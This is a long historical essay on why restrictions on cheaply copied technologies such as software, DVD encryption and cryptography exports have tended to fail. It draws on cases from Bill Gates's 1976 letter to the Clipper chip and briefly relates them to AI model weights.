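# Cheap copying and the failure of technology restrictions, from cryptography and file sharing to AI

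## What makes a technology easy or hard to restrict

A technology restriction is a rule or technical measure that limits who may make, own, copy or use a technology. Governments issue export controls, which require a licence before anyone sends a good, a program or know-how abroad or gives it to a foreigner. Legislatures ban tools, courts fine users, and companies build locks into their own products. Since the 1970s, governments and firms have tried such measures on software, cryptography, music and film files, consumer drones and gene-editing kits, with very uneven results. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case. It is an awkward one because building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, takes enormous computing power, but the finished model is a file of numbers that can be copied like any other file.

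### Development cost, copying cost and entry cost

A technology's development cost is what its first maker spends on research, failed prototypes and the plant. Its copying cost is what one more working copy costs once the first exists. Its entry cost is what a newcomer must spend to make or use it at a useful level, which for many tools means one person at home with one copy. Once a copy is outside its maker's control, the development cost no longer helps restrict the technology, and the copying and entry costs determine how fast it spreads.

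A commercial computer program may cost its publisher millions to write, but copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone who wants a copy probably already owns the computer needed to make one. Each nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium. Anyone making their first weapon has to build a plant to produce this material, and gets nothing of military use until the plant has made enough for a whole weapon.

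Most manufactured goods fall somewhere in between. In a 1981 study, which Edwin Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist and his colleagues asked chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms what it had cost to bring 48 new products to market and what it cost a rival to imitate each one legally. (For 14 products no imitator had yet appeared, so the innovating firm estimated the cost.) On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, though, it cost less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. For one in seven it was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from long practice that no patent disclosed.

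Patents legally restrict this kind of imitation, but their effect was modest. They raised imitators' costs by a median of 11 percent, or about 30 percent for prescription drugs, and rivals still imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. These are all costs of entering a market, since a rival had to design, build and market its own product, which someone duplicating a digital file doesn't have to do.

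### Few suppliers or many users

A chokepoint is a step in making or using a technology that few suppliers control, so that an authority can enforce a rule there. If ten firms make a part that every user needs, an inspector can visit all ten, each firm has a licence and a reputation to lose, and a firm that refuses a sale blocks everyone who would have depended on it. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, gives the example of synthetic DNA in *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010). An authority could register each new DNA synthesizer, license the firms that make genes to order, or require those firms to check orders for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Michael Tu, who wrote the report's chapter on historical lessons, adds that denying people a technology works best early, while suppliers are few, and becomes less effective as the technology spreads around the world.

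Without a chokepoint, the authority must police users one by one, and if it can bring only a fixed number of cases, the expected penalty for each user falls as the number of offenders grows. If an agency can bring 1,000 cases a year, each ending in a $500 fine, and there are 10,000 offenders, each has a one-in-ten risk of being fined, so the expected cost of offending is $50. With ten million offenders, the expected cost is five cents.

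Users can also buy tools to evade a rule. In *When Code Isn't Law*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2003) describes a driver for whom going 80 miles an hour in a 55 zone is worth $50. With a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine, speeding costs $100 on average, so the driver obeys. If a $40 radar detector removes any chance of a fine, the driver comes out $10 ahead by speeding. Wu reasons that people generally evade a rule when the expected benefit exceeds the price of the evasion tool plus any expected punishment that remains. If the tool is perfect, the size of the fine no longer matters, and obedience depends only on the tool's price. At $1, the detector might be worth buying even under a limit of 100 miles an hour, which burdens hardly anyone.

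When the evasion tool is a program, its price falls toward zero and one skilled person can equip everybody else. Microsoft engineers made this argument about copied music and films in 2002. Wu also explains why scattered users evade rules more often than they try to change them. The buyer of a radar detector keeps the whole benefit. A campaign to repeal the speed limit might cost $100,000 and be worth $5 million in total to 100,000 drivers, but each driver gains from repeal whether or not they contributed, so the campaign never starts. A government can ban the detector, as some US states do. That shifts enforcement from drivers back to sellers, which helps as long as the sellers are few and easy to find.

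In *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* (2017), the US government scientists Kusnezov and Jones treat a lasting treaty as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Cold War arms control involved few players because becoming a nuclear power cost so much. Hacking and gene editing involve many, whom Kusnezov and Jones model as people who learn from what has worked before. In their model, α is the rate at which players forget past results, between 0 and 1, and β is how strongly past success influences the next choice. For a large number of players p, behaviour becomes stable only if α/β is at least about √p. With 10,000 players, β would have to be about 0.01 or less. People would then be choosing almost at random, and it is hard to imagine a regulation that would make them do so.

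The model's result is suggestive at best, because Kusnezov and Jones chose the ranges for α and β by plausibility, without data on hackers or biologists. They also write of games that have no Nash equilibrium, but John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one if players may randomise. Their model shows instead that learning players may never settle on it. Even so, an agreement among a handful of governments is a poor template for a rule that millions of people must keep.

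### The nuclear contrast

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences has published a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology as problems of control. In its closing chapter, *Concluding Observations*, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, information technology as the hardest, and biology in between, adapting an idea from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. The comparison's figures date from about 2015.

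| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical materials | Mainly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium | More than 125 pathogens and toxins under export control, plus nine categories of equipment | None |
| Holders | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants; fewer than ten countries that supply the technology | Government, academic and industrial laboratories in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
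| Civilian uses | Few, chiefly energy and research | Many, including medicine and agriculture | Unlimited |
| Difficulty of making a weapon | Very high; takes a national programme | Pathogens ever cheaper to make, effective dissemination still hard | Low for most cyber weapons, high for the most advanced |

Harris concludes that the lack of chokepoints makes it nearly impossible to control the development of cyber weapons. Tucker gives some physical reasons why biological weapons are harder to restrict than nuclear ones. Weapon-grade uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature, are expensive to produce and give off radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. Bacteria and viruses occur in nature and multiply by themselves, so inspectors cannot keep accounts of a stock that grows overnight.

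Materials are only part of Harris's explanation. National governments ran nuclear technology from the start, and its destructive power was clear after Hiroshima. When Harris wrote, cyberattacks had caused large commercial losses but no deaths, and governments including the United States wanted to keep the option of using them. Harris concludes that states accept limits on themselves when they fear mass loss of life or get something in return. A chokepoint therefore makes control possible, but someone must also be willing to use it.

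The nuclear case also shows that a stolen design can be hard to turn into a working machine. A. Q. Khan, who went on to lead Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, stole plans for centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) from the European consortium Urenco, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the theft slowed the spread of nuclear weapons on balance. The plans were incomplete and described a model that Urenco had already dropped. They also came without tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people gain by doing and cannot write down, such as why the designers chose one material or tolerance over another. The nuclear scientist Scott Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler machine on their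 own took an average of two. Khan's customers also all used the same parts, which US and British intelligence could track.

The comparison of six years with two is imperfect because Pakistan had taken on a more difficult machine. North Korea chose a better design from Khan's range and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. But for most of Khan's customers, the blueprint was the easy part to get, and they lacked the materials, skilled staff and functioning industry to use it. For any technology that escapes control, it matters how much of this a newcomer still has to supply after obtaining a copy.

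### Tucker's criteria

Tucker's 2010 report and the 2012 book that grew out of it, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, turn contrasts like these into five criteria for judging how governable a technology is. Tucker and the contributors scored 14 emerging biological and chemical technologies high, medium or low on each criterion, then averaged the scores into an overall rating.

Where copying is the worry, the criterion that matters most is embodiment, meaning whether the technology consists of hardware or of information. An authority can register a machine or stop it at a border. Information travels in writing or over a wire, and usually nobody notices. The other four are:

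- **Maturity.** Control is easiest when a technology is in prototype or newly on sale, because by then people can judge its dangers and it is not yet everywhere.
- **Rate of advance.** Rules keep up more easily with slow progress.
- **Convergence.** A technology that draws on one or two disciplines involves fewer professional communities that a regulator has to win over.
- **International diffusion.** The fewer countries have it, the fewer must agree.

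Chemical micro process devices, miniature reactors for making chemicals, scored high overall. They are hardware, and about 20 vendors sold them. RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off, scored low because any ordinary molecular biology laboratory has the equipment. For technologies with low scores, Tucker could recommend little beyond education and codes of conduct.

In *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, his review of the 2012 book for the Arms Control Association, Michael Moodie praised the book's rigour but asked whether a different group of equal expertise would have reached the same judgements. The scores give reason for this doubt. In 2010 the synthesis of viral genomes, which means building a virus's genetic material from chemicals, was rated high overall, although its individual scores of one high, three mediums and a low average to medium. By 2012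 it had dropped out of the group that ranked high for both risk and governability, and psychoactive drug research had moved up from the least governable class.

The generous rating of 2010 had a decent reason behind it that doesn't show in the average. Only about 50 companies in the world then made gene-length DNA, and many of them already screened their customers. Tucker notes that a technology drawing on many fields can still depend on one element where an authority can step in. One good chokepoint may matter more than middling ratings on everything else.

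Hardware and information are also harder to separate than the checklist implies. In a review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, Sprinkle (2013) mentions an objection by Alexander Kelle, one of its contributors, that DNA is a tangible substance but also encodes information. AI combines the two as well. Developers need thousands of chips to train a model, which is the basis of the case for controlling AI through computing power, but the model weights, the numbers learned in training, are pure information.

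### Measures of a restriction's effect

People who argue about restrictions tend to ask whether they worked, and the answer is nearly always "partly". Five narrower measures say more.

- **Delay** is how much later people got the technology than they would have without the restriction.
- **Number of users** is how many people ended up with it. A tool that a few hundred experts can get is a different problem from one in every home.
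- **Quality available** is how good the version was that reached them, compared with the best one in existence.
- **Price** is what they paid, in money, time, effort or legal risk. The 11 percent that patents added to an imitator's costs belongs here.
- **Displacement** is what happens when users move to another tool, place or supplier and do not stop. Kusnezov and Jones expect strict local rules on gene editing to drive the work to more permissive countries, and Montgomery wants governments to consider such alternative routes before they put export controls on a new technology.

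Displacement can make the other measures misleading. When use of one tool falls, people may have switched to substitutes, so the fall proves little until someone counts the substitutes' users too. Delay is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. Better evidence comes from comparing places or periods that had different rules but were otherwise similar. Without such comparisons, an estimate of delay is an informed guess.

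A restriction that fails to prevent a technology's spread can still delay it. Perhaps few restrictions do more than that in the long run, since, in the words of the Academy's volume, "what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow". The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Tucker thinks early rules can leave lasting norms even after their direct effect has faded. The firms in Mansfield's sample used the time commercially. They kept launching products that they knew rivals could copy for about two-thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to make a profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

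## Software copy protection, from 1976 to the move online

In February 1976 Bill Gates, then twenty, accused most owners of the Altair 8800, a hobby computer sold as a kit, of stealing his first product. He and Paul Allen had written a version of the programming language BASIC for the machine and supplied it on punched paper tape. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (1976), he complained that fewer than 10 percent of Altair owners had bought it and that royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 per hour of work. According to Borchers's *Bill Gates' open letter to hobbyists*, which draws on Gates's memoirs, the copying began when someone took a tape of the unfinished program from a box at a hotel demonstration. The tape reached a member of the Homebrew Computer Club, who made seventy copies, handed them out at a meeting and urged everyone to make more. Hundreds of copies were circulating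 before the finished version went on sale.

The 10 percent figure compares the number of buyers with the number of machines, so it doesn't show how many of the other owners used BASIC or how many of those users would have paid for it. The industry's later estimates of its losses had the same gap.

In 1976 the law gave Gates little help. Maher (2015) explains in *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 1*, part of a history of computer games, that US copyright did not clearly cover programs in the binary form that computers run. Congress added software to copyright law in 1980 and gave people who owned a copy of a program the right to make backups, but an appeals court did not settle whether copyright covered binary code until 1983. Even then, publishers saw little sense in suing teenagers who swapped games at school, so they turned to copy protection.

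### Locks on disks

A floppy disk stores data in rings called tracks, which are divided into sectors. Each sector has a numbered label that gives its location. In 1979 Microsoft sold a game, *Adventure*, on a disk whose tracks were numbered 127, 125, 123 and so on down to 61, instead of the usual 1 to 34. A small program at the start of the disk allowed the computer to read the nonstandard numbers. Ordinary copying software couldn't read them, so it failed.

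Nick Andrew, an Australian teenager, got past this in about two days, according to Maher's *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3* (2016). He wrote a copier that could handle the numbering, then changed it to read the nonstandard tracks and write normal ones. After that, anyone could duplicate the game with everyday tools. His method exploited the fact that every such disk had to contain the instructions for reading itself, or paying customers could not have used it. The 1983 game *Ultima III* had a much more elaborate format, but crackers (people who remove copy protection) could save the game's own disk-reading routine and use it to make a normal copy.

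A better form of copy protection used marks that a home disk drive could read but not write. According to MartyPC's *PC Floppy Copy Protection* (2024), Softguard's Superlok, which Lotus and Ashton-Tate used for their business programs, needed a special track that only professional duplicating equipment could write. A cracker had to find and disable the part of the program that checked for the mark.

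The game *Dungeon Master*, released for the Atari ST in December 1987, was unusually hard to crack. Its maker, FTL, recorded one bit so ambiguously that the drive read it sometimes as 0 and sometimes as 1. Copying the disk turned it into an ordinary bit with a fixed value. The game read the bit repeatedly, and if the value never changed, it treated the disk as a copy. About half a dozen checks did this, one of them hidden in the graphics file, and a failed check did not cause errors until minutes later. Crackers kept releasing versions that turned out to be broken.

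Most disk protection was cracked within a day or two, but *Dungeon Master*'s held for more than a year, which is most of a game's selling life. Doug Bell, who wrote both the game and the software part of its protection, said that FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs, and he credited the protection. The game was also one of the most admired of its time, so nobody can say how many of those sales the protection produced, but Maher reports that many habitual pirates gave up and bought it.

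### Hardware keys and licence checks

Makers of expensive software could put the copy protection in a separate device. Autodesk, which made the drafting program AutoCAD, shipped a small plug for the computer's serial port. The program sent the plug a number, the plug's circuit calculated an answer, and the program ran only if the answer was right. Users could easily copy the disk, but the copy wouldn't run without the plug.

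A cheaper method is to tie the program to one computer through an identifying number, such as the address built into its network card. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers wrote that this works only if users cannot fake the number and nobody can edit the check out of the program. Both are hard to guarantee on a computer that the user controls. They wrote that every software protection system in use by then had been broken.

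In the US, some of Autodesk's rivals advertised their products as free of locks, and other firms sold tools that claimed to defeat the plug Autodesk used as a hardware lock. Walker (1986), in *Why We're Removing the Hardware Lock*, a memo by the company's co-founder, conceded that the lock had not increased sales much and was losing the company customers' goodwill. Walker saw one argument for keeping the lock longer: users with unlicensed copies might be waiting to see whether Autodesk would remove it before they paid $2,750 for each copy. Autodesk removed the lock in the US in November 1986 but kept it on versions sold abroad, where it met none of the same trouble.

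### Why business publishers gave up

Copy protection caused the most trouble for people who had paid. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, was designed to write over the disk it ran from. Its makers assumed that the write-protect tab on genuine disks would keep those safe, but some Apple drives ignored the tab, and the program destroyed customers' originals. Dan Bricklin, VisiCalc's co-creator, told this story in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded discussion among industry veterans. He also recalled that the cost of helping customers with protected programs made copy protection hard to justify.

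Hard disks made copy protection more inconvenient, because people wanted to install a program once and put the floppy away. When Ashton-Tate (1986) announced that it would remove protection from all its products, it blamed the difficulty of installing them and backing them up, and said in the same press release that illegal copying was increasing. *Lotus Finally Drops Copy Protection* (Warner, 1987) reported that Lotus followed in September 1987, with the next versions of 1-2-3 and Symphony. Borland was already charging more for unprotected software in early 1985, when it advertised its Sidekick program at $55 with protection and $85 without, according to smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 29*. Vault, a protection company, lost its market by announcing a version that would wipe pirates' hard disks, which software publishers wanted nothing to do with, according to Hackaday's *PC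 Floppy Copy Protection* (2024).

Bricklin said that sales of every protected product rose after its publisher removed the lock. This is one participant's memory of a market that was growing fast anyway, but it could be true because of what economists call a network effect. A spreadsheet is worth more to each user when many others use it, because they can exchange files and teach one another. Suppose a locked program has 1,000 buyers at $100, for sales of $100,000. Without the lock, 200 of them copy it and so do 500 people who would never have paid, leaving 800 buyers among 1,500 users. If the larger user base makes the program worth $130 to each buyer, the publisher can charge that and take in $104,000. At any price under $125, it would take in less than it did with the lock. Copying therefore helps a seller only when most copiers would not have bought the program and the larger user base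 raises its value.

Business software could meet those conditions. Bricklin said that publishers gave cheap copies to schools because students who had learned a program would buy it later. A single-player game gains much less from other people's use and sells for a shorter time, which may be why game publishers kept copy protection longer.

Publishers of business software could also collect payment through audits of their customers. In 1988 the Software Publishers Association, their US trade body, wrote to the car rental firm Hertz asking to audit its computers. Hertz checked about 500 machines overnight against its purchase records and found 96 percent of its copies legal. It had offered $70,000 before the count was finished, but settled for about $30,000. Ken Wasch, who ran the association, said such settlements brought in up to $3.5 million a year, and he believed fear of an audit lifted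 sales in the mid-1990s. Large companies keep records and have reputations to protect, so they are nearly as easy to police as suppliers.

This did not reach home users, whom the association thought unprofitable to pursue, and it did little about small offices, where ten people might share one copy. It hardly worked abroad. In Hong Kong in 1987, more than 60 customs inspectors, with information from American firms, raided nine sites and arrested ten people, according to Ashton-Tate's *Seven U.S. Companies Take Action to Fight Software Copyright Infringement* (1987). Wasch later spent $250,000 on cases against a few pirates in Malaysia and concluded that hundreds were ready to replace them.

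### Estimates of piracy

Wasch explained how the association made the yearly estimates of piracy it published. It knew how many programs its members had sold in each country and roughly how many computers people had bought there. It then assumed a normal number of programs per computer, which surveys of law-abiding American companies put at about five. It used about the same figure for western Europe and a lower one, such as 2.5, for poorer countries. It multiplied this figure by the number of computers, subtracted the programs actually sold, and counted the rest as pirated.

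The estimated piracy rate depends heavily on how many programs each computer is assumed to have. In a country with a million computers and 1.5 million programs sold, assuming five programs per computer gives a piracy rate of 70 percent, while assuming 2.5 gives 40 percent. Free programs and those from firms outside the association also inflate the rate. The association estimated its industry's US losses at $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year by assuming that each copier would otherwise have paid the average price. An earlier calculation was even cruder. Vice's *Don't Copy That Floppy* recounts how *Softalk*, a magazine for Apple owners, assumed that each of 10,000 new customers a month would have $100 of pirated software, and announced a monthly loss of $1 million.

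Wasch's figures repeatedly showed that about four in five programs in the United States were legal. The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly recalled reading, possibly about Britain, that there were five copies for every one sold. The estimates are good enough to show that copying was common, and rarer in large American companies than elsewhere, but not to show the effect of any one lock.

### Break once, break everywhere

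Biddle and colleagues called the central weakness of copy protection "break once, break everywhere." A lock has this weakness if whatever defeats it on one machine also works on all the others. Suppose a million people own a locked program and one in 10,000 has the skill to break it. If each break works only on the breaker's own copy, 100 people can remove the lock. If the break is itself a program, any one of those 100 can give it to all the other owners.

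Even if the lock on every copy of a film or song had to be broken separately, it would not hold for long, because people can share an unlocked copy instead of the tool that breaks the lock. How fast the copy or the tool spreads depends on the connections between users. In the 1980s people passed disks by hand or by post, and a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. The engineers noted that even a weak lock is highly effective among small, isolated groups, since most of them contain nobody who can break it. The internet connected these groups, so a copy unlocked in one could reach the others.

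Film studios feared perfect digital copies, so they held back from releasing films in digital form until they had a lock for DVDs, the Content Scramble System (CSS), developed in 1996. CSS scrambled the film, and only a player with a secret key could unscramble it. The studios licensed keys to manufacturers, who had to keep them confidential and stop films from being copied to a computer's hard disk. Licensing gave the studios real control because there were few player makers and they wanted the licence. Congress added legal backing in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and also bans distributing tools made mainly for that purpose. Its exceptions include one for encryption research and one for making programs work together.

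In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed software player and wrote DeCSS, a program that copied a DVD's film to a hard disk without the scrambling. He was apparently trying to build a player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one. By the end of the year hundreds of websites offered DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites refused.

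They then sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and had posted the code with an article about it. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it for the purpose of spreading it. The judges accepted that code can be speech, an issue that had already come up over encryption software, but held that the law could restrict what this code did. They quoted the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, who had written that a pirate publisher used to need a printing press, which the copyright owner could trace and shut down. Everyone who received DeCSS, he argued, could pass on perfect copies of both the tool and the films, so the spread was "potentially … exponential rather than linear".

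Kaplan knew that DeCSS was already widely available when he issued the order, and he hoped mainly to warn others. The code kept spreading through websites and newsgroups, and people printed it on T-shirts. The law had more effect on people with reputations and jobs to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a protection scheme for digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings, and how the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov faced criminal charges.

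CSS did, however, make the studios willing to sell films on disc, and DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, both before and after DeCSS. The trial produced only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to piracy. Film files were large, connections were slow, and a rental cost a few dollars. Biddle and colleagues thought sellers should compete with free copies on price and convenience, since a stronger lock makes the legal product worse than the pirated one.

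### Selling access in place of copies

Autodesk reconsidered its hardware lock in 1990, and in *Blows Against The Hardware Lock*, Walker (1990) asked how the lock would benefit customers. In *Software Piracy*, Walker (1991) looked for things that Autodesk could give to paying users and easily deny to everyone else. He proposed a network of electronic bulletin boards, since people who copied AutoCAD could not copy membership in the network.

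Hosted software applies this idea to the whole product. The program stays on the vendor's server, and the customer uses it through a browser and receives only the results. Users have no disk to copy and cannot edit out the check, because it runs on a machine they do not control. The vendor can close the account of a customer who stops paying. Salesforce, founded in 1999, sold its customer-records software this way from the start, and many publishers that had once shipped disks later did the same. Hosting gave vendors back the control over access that they had lost by selling copies, and it also gave developers of hosted AI models a way to cut off a user.

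Many subscription programs are only partly hosted. Adobe announced in 2013 that it would offer new versions of Photoshop by subscription only, but Photoshop still runs on the customer's own computer and checks its licence over the internet, so a cracker can attack that check just as crackers attacked the copy protection on floppy disks. The protection is strong only where the server does work that the customer's copy needs. Even then, customers can share passwords, an employee or intruder can leak the program, and a competitor can write another that does the same job. The vendor also has to pay for the servers, an expense that sellers of floppy disks never had.

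## Cryptography and export controls from 1976

While software publishers were locking their programs to get paid for each copy, the US government was trying to restrict encryption programs because they made messages unreadable to outsiders, including its own eavesdroppers. An encryption program costs as little to copy as a game, and researchers had published the best designs. Even so, the controls lasted until 2000, and for part of that time they affected what ordinary customers could buy.

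### Public keys and published algorithms

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number, so that nobody without the right key can read it. Two people once had to agree on that number before they could write to each other, which was awkward for strangers on a network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys and makes one of them public. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can unscramble it. A year later three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the number 3. To send the number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, the private key, divides by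 33 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7, so real keys use a product hundreds of digits long, which is very hard to split.

Unlike the buyers of Khan's centrifuge plans, a programmer who has read the paper needs little more than a computer to write the program. The US government itself published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm it adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data, and foreign companies built their own versions.

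But writing a secure program is harder than writing one that works. Stewart Baker, general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA) from 1992 to 1994, recalled in an interview for Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the agency expected small firms to make mistakes it could exploit.

### The attempt to vet research

The new academic work alarmed the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency wanted the kind of power the government claimed over atomic energy information, which counts as secret from the moment someone produces it, but no statute gave it that power over mathematics. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) recounts how the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained in public that the government had too little control over private cryptologic work. By 1980, the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules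 to publications was unconstitutional. A study group of officials, academics and businesspeople then agreed on voluntary review of papers, with one member dissenting. By 1982, researchers had sent the NSA 25 papers without incident.

The government had far more success restricting products. The State Department classed all cryptography as a munition, whatever its purpose, and each export needed its own licence naming the customer. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) point out that approval could take weeks or months, longer than many firms allowed for buying a whole system, and that manufacturers who sold through resellers often didn't know who the customer was. For ordinary goods with some military use, the Commerce Department considered whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, but the munitions law made no allowance for that.

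In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security to quickly approve products that used either of two of the company's algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit DES key.

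A month's protection probably satisfied neither side. It was too short to protect a company's product plans. But interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and Diffie and Landau reason that even weak encryption would have seriously hampered it if a few percent of the world's traffic had been encrypted.

### PGP on the network and on paper

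In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added language to an anti-terrorism bill urging communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages when the law allowed. The proposal did not advance, but it led the programmer Philip Zimmermann to speed up work on his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He released it for free that year, with keys much longer than the export rules permitted. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but it soon spread around the world.

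Under the rules, posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose considered the case. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that one factor was a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code, the text from which a computer builds the program. The government never challenged the book, which was printed in a typeface chosen for easy scanning. Anyone abroad could buy it, scan the pages and have a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a 1997 version.

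In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk of source code from it. The department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a defence article, even though the book printed the same code.

The export controls failed completely to keep PGP inside the country. But PGP mattered less than its fame suggests, because few people used it. Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Jarvis and Martin that only a technical expert could work it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, remembered it as "background noise". According to Baker, the NSA would gladly have let everyone else write encryption programs if it could have stopped companies with more than $10 million a year in revenue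 from doing so. The agency cared about the encryption built into popular software, which a few large firms made.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed giving the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. The Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used a secret NSA algorithm called Skipjack with an 80-bit key. Because Skipjack was secret, only manufacturers working with the government could build it into their products, which gave the government a control it lacked over published algorithms.

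A system called key escrow would let investigators decrypt calls. Each chip contained its own key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, one at the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other at the Treasury. Neither part was useful alone. With each call the chip sent a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could recover it. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts from the agencies, recover the call's key and listen.

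Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper devices that the market would follow. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, report that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Critics objected to trusting the government with a store of everyone's keys. The chips were also expensive and came from a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government had keys to.

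In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that users could get Clipper's strong encryption without the police access. A receiving chip checked the access field only with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try made-up fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The government had made Clipper a federal standard that February, but few adopted it.

Within weeks of the Clipper announcement, 26 of the largest computer companies, including AT&T and IBM, criticised the plan through their trade body. Foley writes instead that industry leaders supported Clipper, and AT&T did agree to build it into a telephone.

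The administration then tried to get key escrow by bargaining. From late 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop systems in which approved private firms would hold spare keys. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on this, and it grew to more than fifty. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition.

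Participants disagree about why the policy failed. Jarvis and Martin credit the industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products if the US government held the keys. Baker thought nobody examined that claim closely, since a company could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with Turkish authorities. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave more weight to the court cases and public anger over privacy. The participants were recalling events from 25 years earlier and had reputations to defend, but the order of events fits the market explanation.

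### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules allowed people to export hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, but not encryption. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned an exportable hash function into an encryption program, and asked for permission to publish it. When he still had no permission after several years, he sued in February 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's backing.

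In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because they set no deadline for decisions and did not provide for judicial review. When the government moved encryption to a different set of rules, she struck those down too.

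An appeals panel upheld the district judge's ruling for Daniel Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. New regulations allowed the government to have the case declared moot, avoiding a Supreme Court ruling, so it left no binding precedent. Phil Karn had also sued, over the export of a disk of encryption source code, but a Washington judge dismissed his claim in March 1996, calling the matter a political question. The courts never settled whether the First Amendment protects the export of code, and people now raise the same question about the weights of AI models.

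Uncertainty about what the controls covered deterred people. Peter Junger, a law professor, could not get a clear answer on whether he could teach his own simple encryption program to a class that included foreign students. John Gilmore, another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in 1994 that the government benefited from leaving the rules unclear, because people who had the right to export feared that they didn't.

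### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Exporters still needed licences, and the State Department staff who had handled them moved to Commerce too. The government freed 56-bit products for export in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Longer keys seemed to cost no more to build or run, so buyers saw no reason to accept shorter ones.

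Later that year Washington persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. European governments, which had disagreed about encryption, now wanted protection from American eavesdropping.

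In Congress, 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. Before it could reach a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the administration would do much the same by regulation. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products, which had millions of users, with any key length after a single government review, normally limited to 30 days. Someone who posted free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department. The government kept its controls where there were few customers, on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, the main target of American interception.

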